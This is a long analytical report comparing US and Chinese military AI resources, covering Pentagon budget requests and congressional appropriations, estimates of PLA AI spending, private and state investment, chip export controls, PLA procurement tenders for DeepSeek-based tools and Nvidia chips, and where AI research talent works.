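The sorting is approximate. Some of the $6.8 billion probably pays for equipment, and some of the $5.7 billion pays for software such as the Maven Smart System. The broad total includes the $14.4 billion for shooting down or jamming other people's drones, which many analysts wouldn't call military AI, but leaves out drones that the services buy through their own accounts. Even so, the broad total is almost 17 times the narrow one.

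### What Congress has approved

Of the broad total, $99.6 billion, or 88 per cent, depended on a reconciliation bill. The Department of War asked for $1.1 trillion through the ordinary annual process and $350 billion through reconciliation. The $350 billion included all $46 billion for the AI arsenal and $53.6 billion of DAWG's money.

Hurst gave three reasons for funding high priorities through reconciliation. The Pentagon has more freedom over when it commits the money, the method suits one-time increases, and it suits technology that changes quickly. He was in effect asking for some of the flexibility that people attribute to the Chinese government.

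Senate appropriators criticise one-time defence funding in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. They argue that companies invest in new factories when they expect steady orders, and that one-time money undermines that expectation. They also point out that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. If they are right, a sudden increase in funding buys less than the same amount spread over several years, and the same would apply if a Chinese leader ordered a sudden surge.

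By August 2026 three of the four congressional defence committees had released bills, and none included the $350 billion. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026) lists DAWG first among the losses. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty*. The summary in the committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) gives DAWG $1 billion, the amount in the ordinary request. The committee also promises "maximum support" for applied AI, but the summary lists no money for the arsenal.

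The Senate committee's draft was more generous. It spread its extra $3 billion for DAWG across the services and moved nearly $69 billion from the one-time request into annual funding. But munitions contracts, missile defence and the F-35 fighter seem to account for about $56 billion of that $69 billion, based on figures in the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. The remaining $13 billion or so could cover only a fraction of the AI arsenal, even if all of it went there.

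House Republicans also passed a plan for a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for defence, most of which would have gone to replacing munitions and covering other costs of the war with Iran. In late August the Senate majority leader, John Thune, still lacked the votes for it, according to Breaking Defense's *The fight over the FY27 defense budget is on*. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said on 23 November that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation.

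In early December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year, Congress had still not passed the main defence spending bill, and the Pentagon was running on a stopgap law. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announced a bill on 8 December that would extend the stopgap and fund two other areas for the full year. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would move the deadline from 11 December to 19 March 2027. The House also published the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that day. An authorisation act sets policy and permits spending, but the Pentagon still needs an appropriation to get the money.

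| Stage | DAWG ($ billion) | AI arsenal ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | 54.6 | 46.0 |
| Part that depends on reconciliation | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| House committee's bill | 1.0 | None listed in its summary |
| Senate committee's draft | 3.0 added | A fraction at most |
| New full-year money enacted by 8 December 2026 | None | None |

This episode supports the claim that a democratic government has more trouble directing money. The president wanted to put about $100 billion into drones and AI infrastructure but had not got it, even though his party controlled both chambers of Congress. Xi does not need to persuade legislators such as Senator McConnell to fund his priorities.

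But a refusal to add $100 billion is not a cut. Without reconciliation, the AI and joint command heading still contains up to $12.5 billion, and the committees had agreed to an ordinary defence budget about $242 billion above the previous year's. It is much harder to determine whether $12.5 billion is more than China spends.

### What China spends on military AI

The best-known estimate of the PLA's spending on AI dates from 2021. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. They thought this was broadly similar to the Pentagon's spending at the time.

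Researchers can estimate national spending on military AI from a few hundred contracts by applying AI's share of published purchases to the whole equipment budget. As an illustration, if AI makes up 2 per cent of published purchases and the PLA spends $80 billion a year on equipment, AI spending comes to $1.6 billion. This assumes that AI's share is the same in secret purchases as in published ones. The share in secret purchases could easily be higher, since an army has more reason to hide a targeting system than an order for office computers. It could also be lower, because secret budgets pay for submarines and nuclear missiles, which cost a great deal and contain little AI. The method also misses research inside military institutes that never becomes a purchase.

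Scaling up the old figure gives a rough range. China's official defence budget has risen from about $178 billion in 2020 to $276.7 billion. If AI still took the same share, the PLA would now spend about $2.5 billion on it. That is probably too low, because AI has improved so much since then and Chinese military writing emphasises it heavily. If AI's share has tripled, the figure is $7.5 billion, and if it has grown tenfold, $25 billion. The public record doesn't rule out any of these figures.

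No later estimate of the PLA's total AI spending is reliable. The Pentagon's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes China as speeding up work on military AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles, and says the announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as party leader. Published contracts provide some evidence of what the PLA buys, but their total value is only a minimum estimate of its spending.

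The $1.6 billion figure for China, which still circulates, is not directly comparable with the $58.5 billion American request. The Chinese figure is an estimate of actual purchases in 2020, while the American one is a request for 2027 that has not been funded and includes several years of data centres. The ratio of more than 35 to one between them is therefore not a reliable measure of how far the United States outspends China. The Pentagon's narrow request of $6.8 billion offers a fairer, though still imperfect, comparison, but the result depends on which guess about AI's share one accepts.

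### Private investment

Most of the money behind AI is civilian, and the United States has far more of it than China. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. The ratio was 23 to one, up from about 12 to one in 2024, when the figures in the previous edition were $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion.

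These figures cover money that AI companies raise from outside investors. They leave out what established companies spend on their own AI, which matters particularly for China. DeepSeek, one of its leading developers, developed inside a hedge fund that financed it. Alibaba funds its Qwen models with revenue from online shopping and cloud services. A few giant funding rounds dominate the American total, and some of that money comes from Japan and the Gulf states.

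Capital spending by large companies includes some of what the investment figures miss. In early 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, most of it for data centres and chips. In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to spend RMB 380 billion ($53 billion) over three years. Amazon alone therefore planned to spend about 11 times as much a year as Alibaba, though its total includes warehouses and delivery vans.

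### State money in China

Private investment figures understate China's capital because the state also invests. It does so mainly through government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries and try to attract private money alongside it. Central ministries, provinces and cities all run these funds. Government funds put roughly $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to a Stanford estimate that ChinaTechNews cites.

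Spread evenly over those 24 years, this comes to $7.7 billion a year, but an even spread is unrealistic because guidance funds became common only in the mid-2010s. If all the money had gone out in the last ten years of the period, the annual figure would be $18.4 billion, which is more than private investors put into Chinese AI in 2025. Either way, the state is a major investor, which supports the premise that the Chinese government can steer capital. However, this money went to AI companies in general, and backing a maker of voice assistants, for example, does nothing for the PLA.

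Newer commitments are larger. In 2025 the government announced a national venture capital fund that aims to attract about RMB 1 trillion ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and several other technologies. The state-owned Bank of China promised at least RMB 1 trillion in financing for the AI industry over five years. Neither amount can simply be added to the investment figures. The fund's total is a target, and guidance funds have often raised less than they aimed for. Much of the bank's money will be loans, which companies have to repay, and the bank may also count lending it would have done anyway.

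Washington has started smaller programmes that resemble China's guidance funds. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to manufacturers of critical technology. The administration wanted to raise the office's loan programme from $1.5 billion to $20.2 billion in fiscal 2027, but put all except $216 million in the reconciliation request, according to Breaking Defense. The plan ran into the same trouble in Congress as the drones did. The budget also contains $1 billion for a new National Security Investment Fund to make what the administration calls "strategic, patient-capital investments", according to Greenberg Traurig.

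### Chips and computing capacity

Money is only useful for AI if it can buy computing power, and China's often can't. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, though it has tightened and loosened the rules over time. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Some restricted chips also reach China illegally. ChinaTechNews reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers had taken some computers containing its chips into China.

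The best public comparison of capacity is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. In its data on about 500 systems, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in early 2025 and China about 15 per cent. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Chinese owners also have good reason not to disclose systems that contain restricted chips, so China's true share may well be higher.

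A chip shortage makes the state's power to direct resources more valuable, because a government that can give its army priority has an advantage over one that has to outbid Meta. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than developing a new one, so the PLA's needs might be small compared with those of China's internet companies. But giving chips to the PLA leaves fewer for the civilian industry, which the PLA relies on for its next generation of models.

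### The break-even share

As the first section showed, if two countries convert resources equally well, the share the smaller one needs to match the larger is the larger country's share multiplied by the ratio of the larger country's resources to the smaller's. Nobody knows what share of American AI resources is military, so the table below assumes 2 per cent for illustration. The last column gives the American share above which China could not match the United States even if it devoted all its AI resources to military use.

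| Measure of resources | United States | China | Ratio | Chinese share that matches 2% | American share China can't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23.1 | 46% | Above 4.3% |
| The same, plus Chinese state funds averaged over 24 years | $285.9bn | $20.1bn | 14.2 | 28% | Above 7.0% |
| The same, plus Chinese state funds averaged over ten years | $285.9bn | $30.8bn | 9.3 | 19% | Above 10.8% |
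| AI computing power in known supercomputers, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5.0 | 10% | Above 20% |
| Total defence spending, 2025 (SIPRI) | $954bn | $335.5bn | 2.8 | 6% | Above 35% |

If only private investment is counted, China would have to devote nearly half of its AI capital to the military to match the United States devoting 2 per cent. Including state funds lowers the required share to at least a fifth but less than a third, which is still a wartime level of effort. The state figures are averages up to 2023, while the private figures are for 2025, so the state figures probably understate what the state now invests. Lower costs in China also reduce the required shares, which would halve if a dollar bought twice as much there.

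The range from 6 to 46 per cent reflects a disagreement about where military AI comes from. If it is mostly equipment that armies pay for themselves, such as drones, sensors and secure data centres, defence budgets are the right comparison. China could then match American spending by giving AI about three times the share of its military budget that the Pentagon does, which a determined leadership could manage. If military AI is mostly commercial frontier models that armies adapt, the right comparison is the private capital that produced the models, and China is a long way behind.

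A government can also fund military AI by moving money from other parts of its defence budget. Five per cent of SIPRI's estimate of Chinese defence spending would be $16.8 billion, more than all private AI investment in China in 2025. The PLA could free up that sum by buying fewer ships, without diverting any money from start-ups. Private investment therefore does not cap China's military AI spending. The supply of chips and engineers is a harder limit, because an army that suddenly doubles its AI budget will not find twice as many of either.

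The Pentagon has the same option on a larger scale. It requested about $12.5 billion for AI and joint command outside reconciliation, roughly equal to China's entire private AI investment for 2025.

### Distillation

China can also narrow the gap by reducing the capital each model needs. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer avoids much of the costly trial and error that went into the stronger model. Distillation is a normal technique within companies. DeepSeek, for example, openly used its R1 model to train smaller ones in January 2025.

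American developers object when rivals train on their models' outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has reasons to publicise the matter. If its count is right, then at ten cents an exchange the collection would cost $1.6 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

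If distillation let a Chinese company build a $3 billion model for $1 billion, and the same saving applied to all Chinese AI investment, China's $12.4 billion would buy as much as $37.2 billion would without distillation. The American advantage in private capital would fall from 23 to one to less than eight to one. To match 2 per cent of American investment, China would need 15 per cent of its own, down from 46 per cent.

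The real saving must be smaller, because it applies only to part of the cost of making models. Distillation doesn't provide the chips to run a model for thousands of users, and the company still has to wait until the American model is on sale. A military also can't use distillation to get the recordings it needs to recognise submarines by their sound.

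## Procurement evidence: what the Chinese military buys and from whom

The PLA advertises many of its purchases on a public website. A tender, or request for proposals, describes what a unit wants to buy and invites suppliers to bid. An award notice names the winner and usually gives the price, but neither document shows that a supplier delivered anything.

The website posts around 25,000 notices a day, according to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, so researchers use software to find those about AI. McFaul and colleagues first searched award notices for a long list of Chinese keywords. They then checked each result's project title against a second keyword list and used an OpenAI language model to apply their definition of military AI to it. A person decided when the two tests disagreed. The second list includes general words such as "server",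 "data" and "simulation", so some of the purchases they counted may be ordinary computing equipment.

### Many small suppliers and a few large ones

The study's 2,857 award notices date from 2023 and 2024. At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts, and 1,560 won one or more. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won at least two and sorted them by self-reported ownership. A nontraditional vendor is one that reports no state ownership.

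| Repeat winners | Number | Contracts won | Total stated value ($ million) | Average stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | 242.9 | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | 43.4 | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 100.8 | $170,048 |

The figures of 40 and 410 follow from the study's other numbers. Nontraditional vendors made up 72 per cent of the repeat winners. They won nearly half of the contracts awarded to repeat winners but received only 26 per cent of the money. People can therefore cite the share of vendors to argue that private companies now equip the PLA, or the share of money to argue that little has changed.

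The split of the money is less certain than it looks in the table. Repeat winners received $387.1 million of the $535.5 million in the dataset. The other $148.4 million apparently went to about 1,200 organisations that won only once, which McFaul and colleagues did not classify. Nontraditional vendors received 19 per cent of all the money if none of these organisations were nontraditional, and 47 per cent if all of them were. The higher share would be $249.2 million, slightly more than the state-owned enterprises received.

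Long-established state-owned groups and defence-linked research institutions held eleven of the top fifteen places among suppliers. China Electronics Technology Group won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Seven universities with close military ties, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, won 114 between them. Research institutes inside the state-owned groups received $132.9 million, more than the combined total for all nontraditional vendors that won multiple contracts.

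iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor with at least 20 contracts. Its sales to the PLA included a system for processing and translating speech. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its owners after the sale. iFlytek helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the vendors they classify as nontraditional almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

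The line between nontraditional vendors and the state sector is blurred. The study's definition of a nontraditional vendor includes the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, although a former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute founded it in 2016 and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in it. Tengden later sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector selling the PLA a complete weapon system.

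McFaul and colleagues compare awards from May to December 2023 with those from the same months of 2024, because a set of notices from January to April 2023 is missing. They report that the number of awards rose by 16 per cent, but their own counts, 1,039 and 1,249, give an increase of 20 per cent. (They may have divided the increase by the later count, which gives 16.8 per cent.) The stated value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Two eight-month periods are too few to establish a trend.

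### Why the total is not an estimate of spending

Only 2,090 of the notices state a value. They total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 per contract and $268 million a year. If the other 767 contracts were worth the same on average, they would add $197 million to the total and raise the annual figure to $366 million.

That is still less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion a year that Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated for 2020. The PLA is very unlikely to have cut its AI spending by three quarters while its leaders were calling for more. Either the older estimate was much too high, or most of the spending goes to classified contracts and in-house research, which the notices don't cover, or both.

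The broad definition that McFaul and colleagues use, however, raises the total. For instance, it includes Chengdu JOUAV Automation's 12 contracts, most of them for drones and related technology. The $535.5 million is therefore a minimum only under the broad definition. A narrow count of the same notices would be smaller, but nobody has published how much smaller.

The 2020 estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Chinese companies had no chatbots to sell then. Fedasiuk and colleagues also used different methods, so comparing the two studies' contract counts does not give a growth rate.

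### What the PLA asks for

Tenders describe the PLA's aims in more detail than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and leaves most robots, vehicles and chips for later studies.

The requests cover a wide range of work. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to detect submarines in sonar recordings, calculate a satellite's orbit, or translate Ukrainian documents. A request for an "intelligent deepfake system" specified a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages that operators could use to put one person's face on another's body. Another request was for a base security system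 with more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones.

Many of the tenders are for software that helps commanders make decisions. Probasco and colleagues link this interest to the PLA's doubts about its own officers' judgement. They also see a concentration on finding ships and submarines, which would help China against the US Navy. Both patterns are impressions from reading the tenders, which they did not count by purpose because many were vague or covered several tasks.

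Most of the budgets are small, and many tenders allow only three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is often running trials, testing many ideas and expecting some to fail. This is a sensible way to buy new technology, but it means that thousands of tenders can involve a modest amount of engineering, since a team with three months and a small budget will mostly adapt existing software.

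Comparing the 9,000 tenders with the 2,857 awards does not show how many requests succeed, because the tenders include early statements of intent and requests for price quotations, and several notices may concern one purchase. Other researchers would also find the tenders hard to check, since the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual ones because of their sensitivity. They could not tell whether the projects produced systems that the PLA later used.

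### DeepSeek, Qwen and models that anyone can download

The PLA can use many of China's best language models without asking the companies that made them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that most Chinese developers release open-weight models. A contractor can download such a model, install it on a military computer and train it further on military documents, possibly without the developer ever knowing.

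DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. Military procurement documents began to name the company in February, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the records of the PLA and the defence industry. Some documents appear more than once, so there are fewer documents than references. The Jamestown Foundation later found dozens of separate documents over six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

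In the Reuters investigation *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, Baptista and Potkin (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that indicated the use of Alibaba's Qwen. Their counts differ from Haver's because each team searched its own collection of records. Haver also saw far more references to DeepSeek than to Qwen or ChatGLM, a family of models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, so DeepSeek's lead in 2025 seems real.

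The requests became more specific over time. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes an August 2025 tender for a DeepSeek system to translate languages, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack". A third tender linked DeepSeek to propaganda systems, and a fourth linked it to software for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. The article also reports requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek. When it appeared, McFaul and Bresnick had not yet published their full study of the PLA's language-model purchases.

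PLA researchers have used foreign models too. In 2024 a group that included staff of the Academy of Military Science reported building a military intelligence model from Llama 13B, released by the American company Meta. Haver found patent applications from PLA institutions that mention other versions of Llama, along with BLOOM, an open-weight model from an international research project. A state-owned shipbuilder's research institute asked for a tool compatible with an OpenAI interface. The Llama paper is better evidence than the patents, because a patent application can mention a model that the applicant has not used.

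Actual purchases for intelligence work are harder to find. Haver identified three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking generative AI for intelligence, and fifteen more that were plausible but unconfirmed. One of the three was a system to detect early signs of infectious disease from online data, rather than to monitor foreign militaries. Haver also warns that the companies selling these tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

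The PLA is still testing DeepSeek's models, and opinion within it is divided. The Jamestown Foundation quotes supporters at the National University of Defense Technology, who value DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and can run on Chinese chips. Experts at an army artillery academy object that R1 is too large for small drones and that V3 sometimes suggests unstable or over-aggressive tactics. Others worry that published code is easier for an enemy to study.

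DeepSeek, the arms maker Norinco and China's defence ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about military use, and Alibaba did not answer questions about Qwen. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders cannot show whether it did, because a contractor that wins a tender for a DeepSeek-based tool could build it from a copy of the model without DeepSeek's help.

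When a small company adapts a public DeepSeek model for a PLA unit, a comparison with the United States should count only that company's work toward the share of AI talent and capital that China directs to the military. The PLA's use of DeepSeek does not by itself show that China directs its best AI talent there.

### American chips in military tenders

The PLA still wants American chips to run the models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which the United States bars from export to China, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. A July 2024 tender sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick say they have seen hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

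The largest collection of such records comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, and over 540 of them name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800, a version that Nvidia made to comply with the first American controls, in 70, and the more powerful H100 in 58. One cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a well-known password-cracking program.

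WireScreen found 374 supplier firms, from large listed companies to shell companies with a single employee. Some sold Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. Others rented out computing time, which leaves no shipment for customs officers to stop. One such deal was worth RMB 20 million ($2.8 million). The records also contain failed tenders and signs of shortages, which show that the export controls had an effect.

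The National University of Defense Technology awarded the biggest contract in the collection, RMB 396 million (about $55 million) for a computing cluster, to Digital China, a technology distributor. That is more than 200 times the average award in McFaul and colleagues' data and about a tenth of their two-year total. If a handful of contracts this large are secret or fall outside the search terms, they could change any estimate of PLA spending.

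Most known purchases of restricted chips are small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips are enough to run and adapt existing models, but American companies train frontier models on tens of thousands. On this evidence, the PLA is using chips to apply civilian models, not to build frontier models of its own.

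Patents give a rough idea of which chips military researchers use. Baptista and Potkin found 35 patent applications from the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons that mention the A100, and 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend chips. They could not tell whether the Nvidia chips had arrived before the 2022 export ban. If most had, the patents show how long old chips stay useful but provide little evidence of smuggling.

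Nvidia disputes that these purchases matter. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. A company spokesman told Reuters that small numbers of old, second-hand chips enable nothing new, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants permission to sell more chips in China. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew about the purchases. McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, concede that the notices do not show how many American chips the PLA uses.

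Chinese policy favours domestic chips. Many tenders require Chinese technology, and Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation told Reuters that the PLA was increasingly using contractors that claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this. Huawei declined to comment on military use of its chips. WireScreen found American chips inside Chinese-branded servers, which is a good reason to treat suppliers' claims with caution.

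### Command or market?

The many small private suppliers may have entered military work because the government drew them in through policy and pressure, or because they saw that the military had money to spend.

Plenty of evidence points to the state's influence. State-owned enterprises received the largest known share of the money and still get most major weapons contracts. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies. Provincial governments invested in Tengden, helping to create a supplier that the PLA then used. The dates also fit, since 73 of the nontraditional vendors that won repeatedly started between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting military-civil fusion.

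The founding dates are limited evidence of the policy's effect. Those were also boom years for technology start-ups in China, so a large group of young companies would probably have existed without the policy. McFaul and colleagues say their data offer little insight into why people founded these firms. Government investment also doesn't amount to compulsion. Tengden's founder, for example, had spent his career designing military aircraft and is unlikely to have needed an order to make military drones.

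The tenders look much more like a market, with thousands of organisations competing for contracts worth a few hundred thousand dollars. They compete partly because a successful public contract can lead to secret ones with higher profits. McFaul and colleagues found that nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 per cent. The notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so the real success rates are lower, perhaps by different amounts for each group.

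To attract bidders, the PLA also publishes tenders that describe what it wants to do to satellites, submarines and public opinion, even though foreign analysts read them. Probasco and colleagues think it accepts this partly to reach commercial companies that it would not find through its usual suppliers. If the PLA could simply assign the right engineers, it would have little reason to advertise its plans. Many tenders also require at least three years of operating experience, which shuts out the newest start-ups, and the PLA would not need to exclude bidders if it could assign engineers itself.

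The DeepSeek contracts fit this pattern. Private companies won most of them, and the Jamestown Foundation suggests these companies may react faster to a changing market than cautious state-owned enterprises. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that builds computers around Huawei's chips, won one of the largest contracts. TRS, a data company, says it has supplied a DeepSeek-based intelligence model to the PLA. These companies advertise their military work to win more of it. TRS reported 90 new defence customers in 2024 for its open-source intelligence business, which brought in RMB 25 million ($3.4 million).

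However, public tenders would look like a market even if the government used compulsion elsewhere. If officials told a leading AI company to lend fifty engineers to a secret laboratory, no one would publish a notice, so the absence of coercion from the tenders is only weak evidence that there is none. Researchers could learn more from the sole-source notices in McFaul and colleagues' data, in which the PLA names a supplier without a competition. A series of such awards to leading private laboratories at prices below cost would suggest pressure.

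The purchases that outsiders can see are best described as a market that the state created and pays for. The government decides what it wants, sets the rules and supports some of the suppliers, and companies decide whether to bid. This gives Chinese leaders real influence over where engineers work, but they exert it through contracts and subsidies, which the Pentagon also uses.

The visible purchases also involve few of China's AI engineers. Nontraditional vendors that won contracts repeatedly received about $50 million a year in contracts with stated values, enough to employ about 840 engineers at a cost of $60,000 a year each. The companies that McFaul and colleagues profile make drones, satellite-data software and simulations, and only iFlytek Digital has close links to a leading model developer. Zhejiang province, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are headquartered, is home to five of the 338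 repeat winners.

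## Evidence on people: where AI talent works

No census counts the people who work on military AI in either country. Auditors found that the Pentagon could not fully identify its own AI workforce, and the Chinese government publishes no comparable figure for the PLA. Civilian counts have problems too. Georgetown's CSET points out that measures of the AI workforce often group together roles that need different skills, so an engineer who trains models and a manager who buys them may both count as AI workers.

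Armed forces can benefit from AI researchers by drawing them into military work, as when a Tsinghua graduate joins a missile maker instead of Alibaba, or by using what they made for civilians, as when a PLA contractor downloads Alibaba's Qwen. Only the first raises the military share in the first section's model, because the second takes nobody away from civilian industry. The claim that China could "direct more talent" to military AI is about moving people into military work, but much of the evidence on talent doesn't measure that.

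| Evidence | What it records | What it can show about military work |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' affiliations | Where people who publish research work | The size of the talent pool, but not how much of it is military |
| Graduates' first jobs | Who hires people as they leave university | People moving to defence employers, including many who don't work on AI |
| Job advertisements | Posts that employers want to fill | Attempts to move people into military work |
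| Patents | What institutions say they have invented | Research by military staff, and sometimes their use of civilian products |
| Surveys | What people say they would do | Mostly willingness to move |
| Protests and resignations | Objections that become public | Opposition to moving people or to military use of their products |

Job advertisements and patents are the weakest of these kinds of evidence. One advertisement may lead to fifty hires or none, and secret laboratories can recruit without advertising. Both governments also keep some military patents secret.

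### Where leading researchers work

Most comparisons of AI talent look at researchers who publish at NeurIPS, the field's largest annual conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, sampled authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences and used the country of their first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 conference.

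| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Chinese graduates who stayed in China | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The United States had more than five times as many of these researchers as China in 2019, but fewer than China by 2025. If the 2025 figures described the whole talent pool, China could match an American military share of 2 per cent with 1.7 per cent of its own researchers. To match the same American share of private capital, China would need 46 per cent of its own. On those figures, a larger Chinese share of researchers would also mean a larger number of them. This is the best support that any of the resource figures give to Amodei's claim, though it is evidence only of what China could do.

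The conference sample probably overstates China's position somewhat. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and that China's open-weight developers may be readier to publish, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive company laboratories. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* reports that Tsinghua was the most common affiliation among authors of the 2025 papers, but Google came second. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) also found that the United States was far ahead as a workplace for the top 2 per cent of researchers, a lead that is not visible in the wider sample. The Economist's figures don't show whether that lead has lasted.

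Other counts put different countries ahead, and they can all be right because they include different people. Digital Science, a data company, counts more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined, but students make up 47 per cent of the Chinese group and about 30 per cent of the Western one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the United States still has more AI talent than any other country.

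The United States has mostly kept the Chinese researchers it already had. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States and ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI.

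Attracting new people is a bigger problem. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Economist. China's government offers people money to return. One of its recruitment programmes pays more than RMB 700,000 ($100,000) a year, plus research grants and help with housing.

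### The researchers behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek's staff show how many capable researchers China now trains without American help. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (June 2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, identifies 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. It traces the careers of 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 per cent, had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Depending on the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41 to 65 per cent.

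Eighty of the authors had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the original 2025 study by Johnston and Zegart, found that 63 per cent of the researchers with American ties had spent only one year in the United States. It also found that only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, whereas The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree. These findings may be compatible, since a year as a visiting researcher leaves an affiliation but no degree.

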